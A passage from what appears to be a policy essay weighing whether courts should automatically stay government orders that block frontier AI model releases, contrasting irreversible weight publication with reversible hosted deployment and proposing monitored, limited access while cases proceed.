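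The objection to a stay is that it could allow the irreversible release of a dangerous model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no court can get the copies back. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but hostile users keep whatever they have learned or built. A wrongful ban, by contrast, usually costs money, which somebody could in principle repay.

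The value of automatic stays depends heavily on the kind of danger, as a rough example shows. If ten orders each block a model for three weeks at a cost of $120 million, and nine are baseless, automatic stays save those nine developers $1.08 billion. If the tenth model then causes $1 billion of damage, the minimum the FRONTIER Act would count, the stays barely pay for themselves, even though nine orders in ten were baseless. They would do great harm if the tenth model caused a $10 billion disaster. This estimate leaves out what the public loses when developers give in to threats, which nobody knows how to price. It also assumes that a dangerous model always does its damage in those three weeks, which makes stays look worse than they are.

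The case for a stay is much better when the developer's decision can be undone. If officials block a move of headquarters or a sale to one ordinary business customer, suspending the order for three weeks does little harm even if the officials were right. The case is weakest for a release of weights, which can't be undone. If the developer hosts the model itself, a judge could allow sales to customers with verified identities while the case continues, with monitoring and the most dangerous functions turned off. The developer would keep some of its income, and the judge would learn something about how the model behaves.

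Releases that cannot be undone would stay blocked until a hearing, which would be held on a short timetable, and the government would pay damages if it lost. The threat of a block would still give the government some leverage. Anthropic knew how fast a judge could move, because in the spring it had obtained an injunction 17 days after suing. When the export letter arrived in June, it made a deal and had its models back in 18 days.
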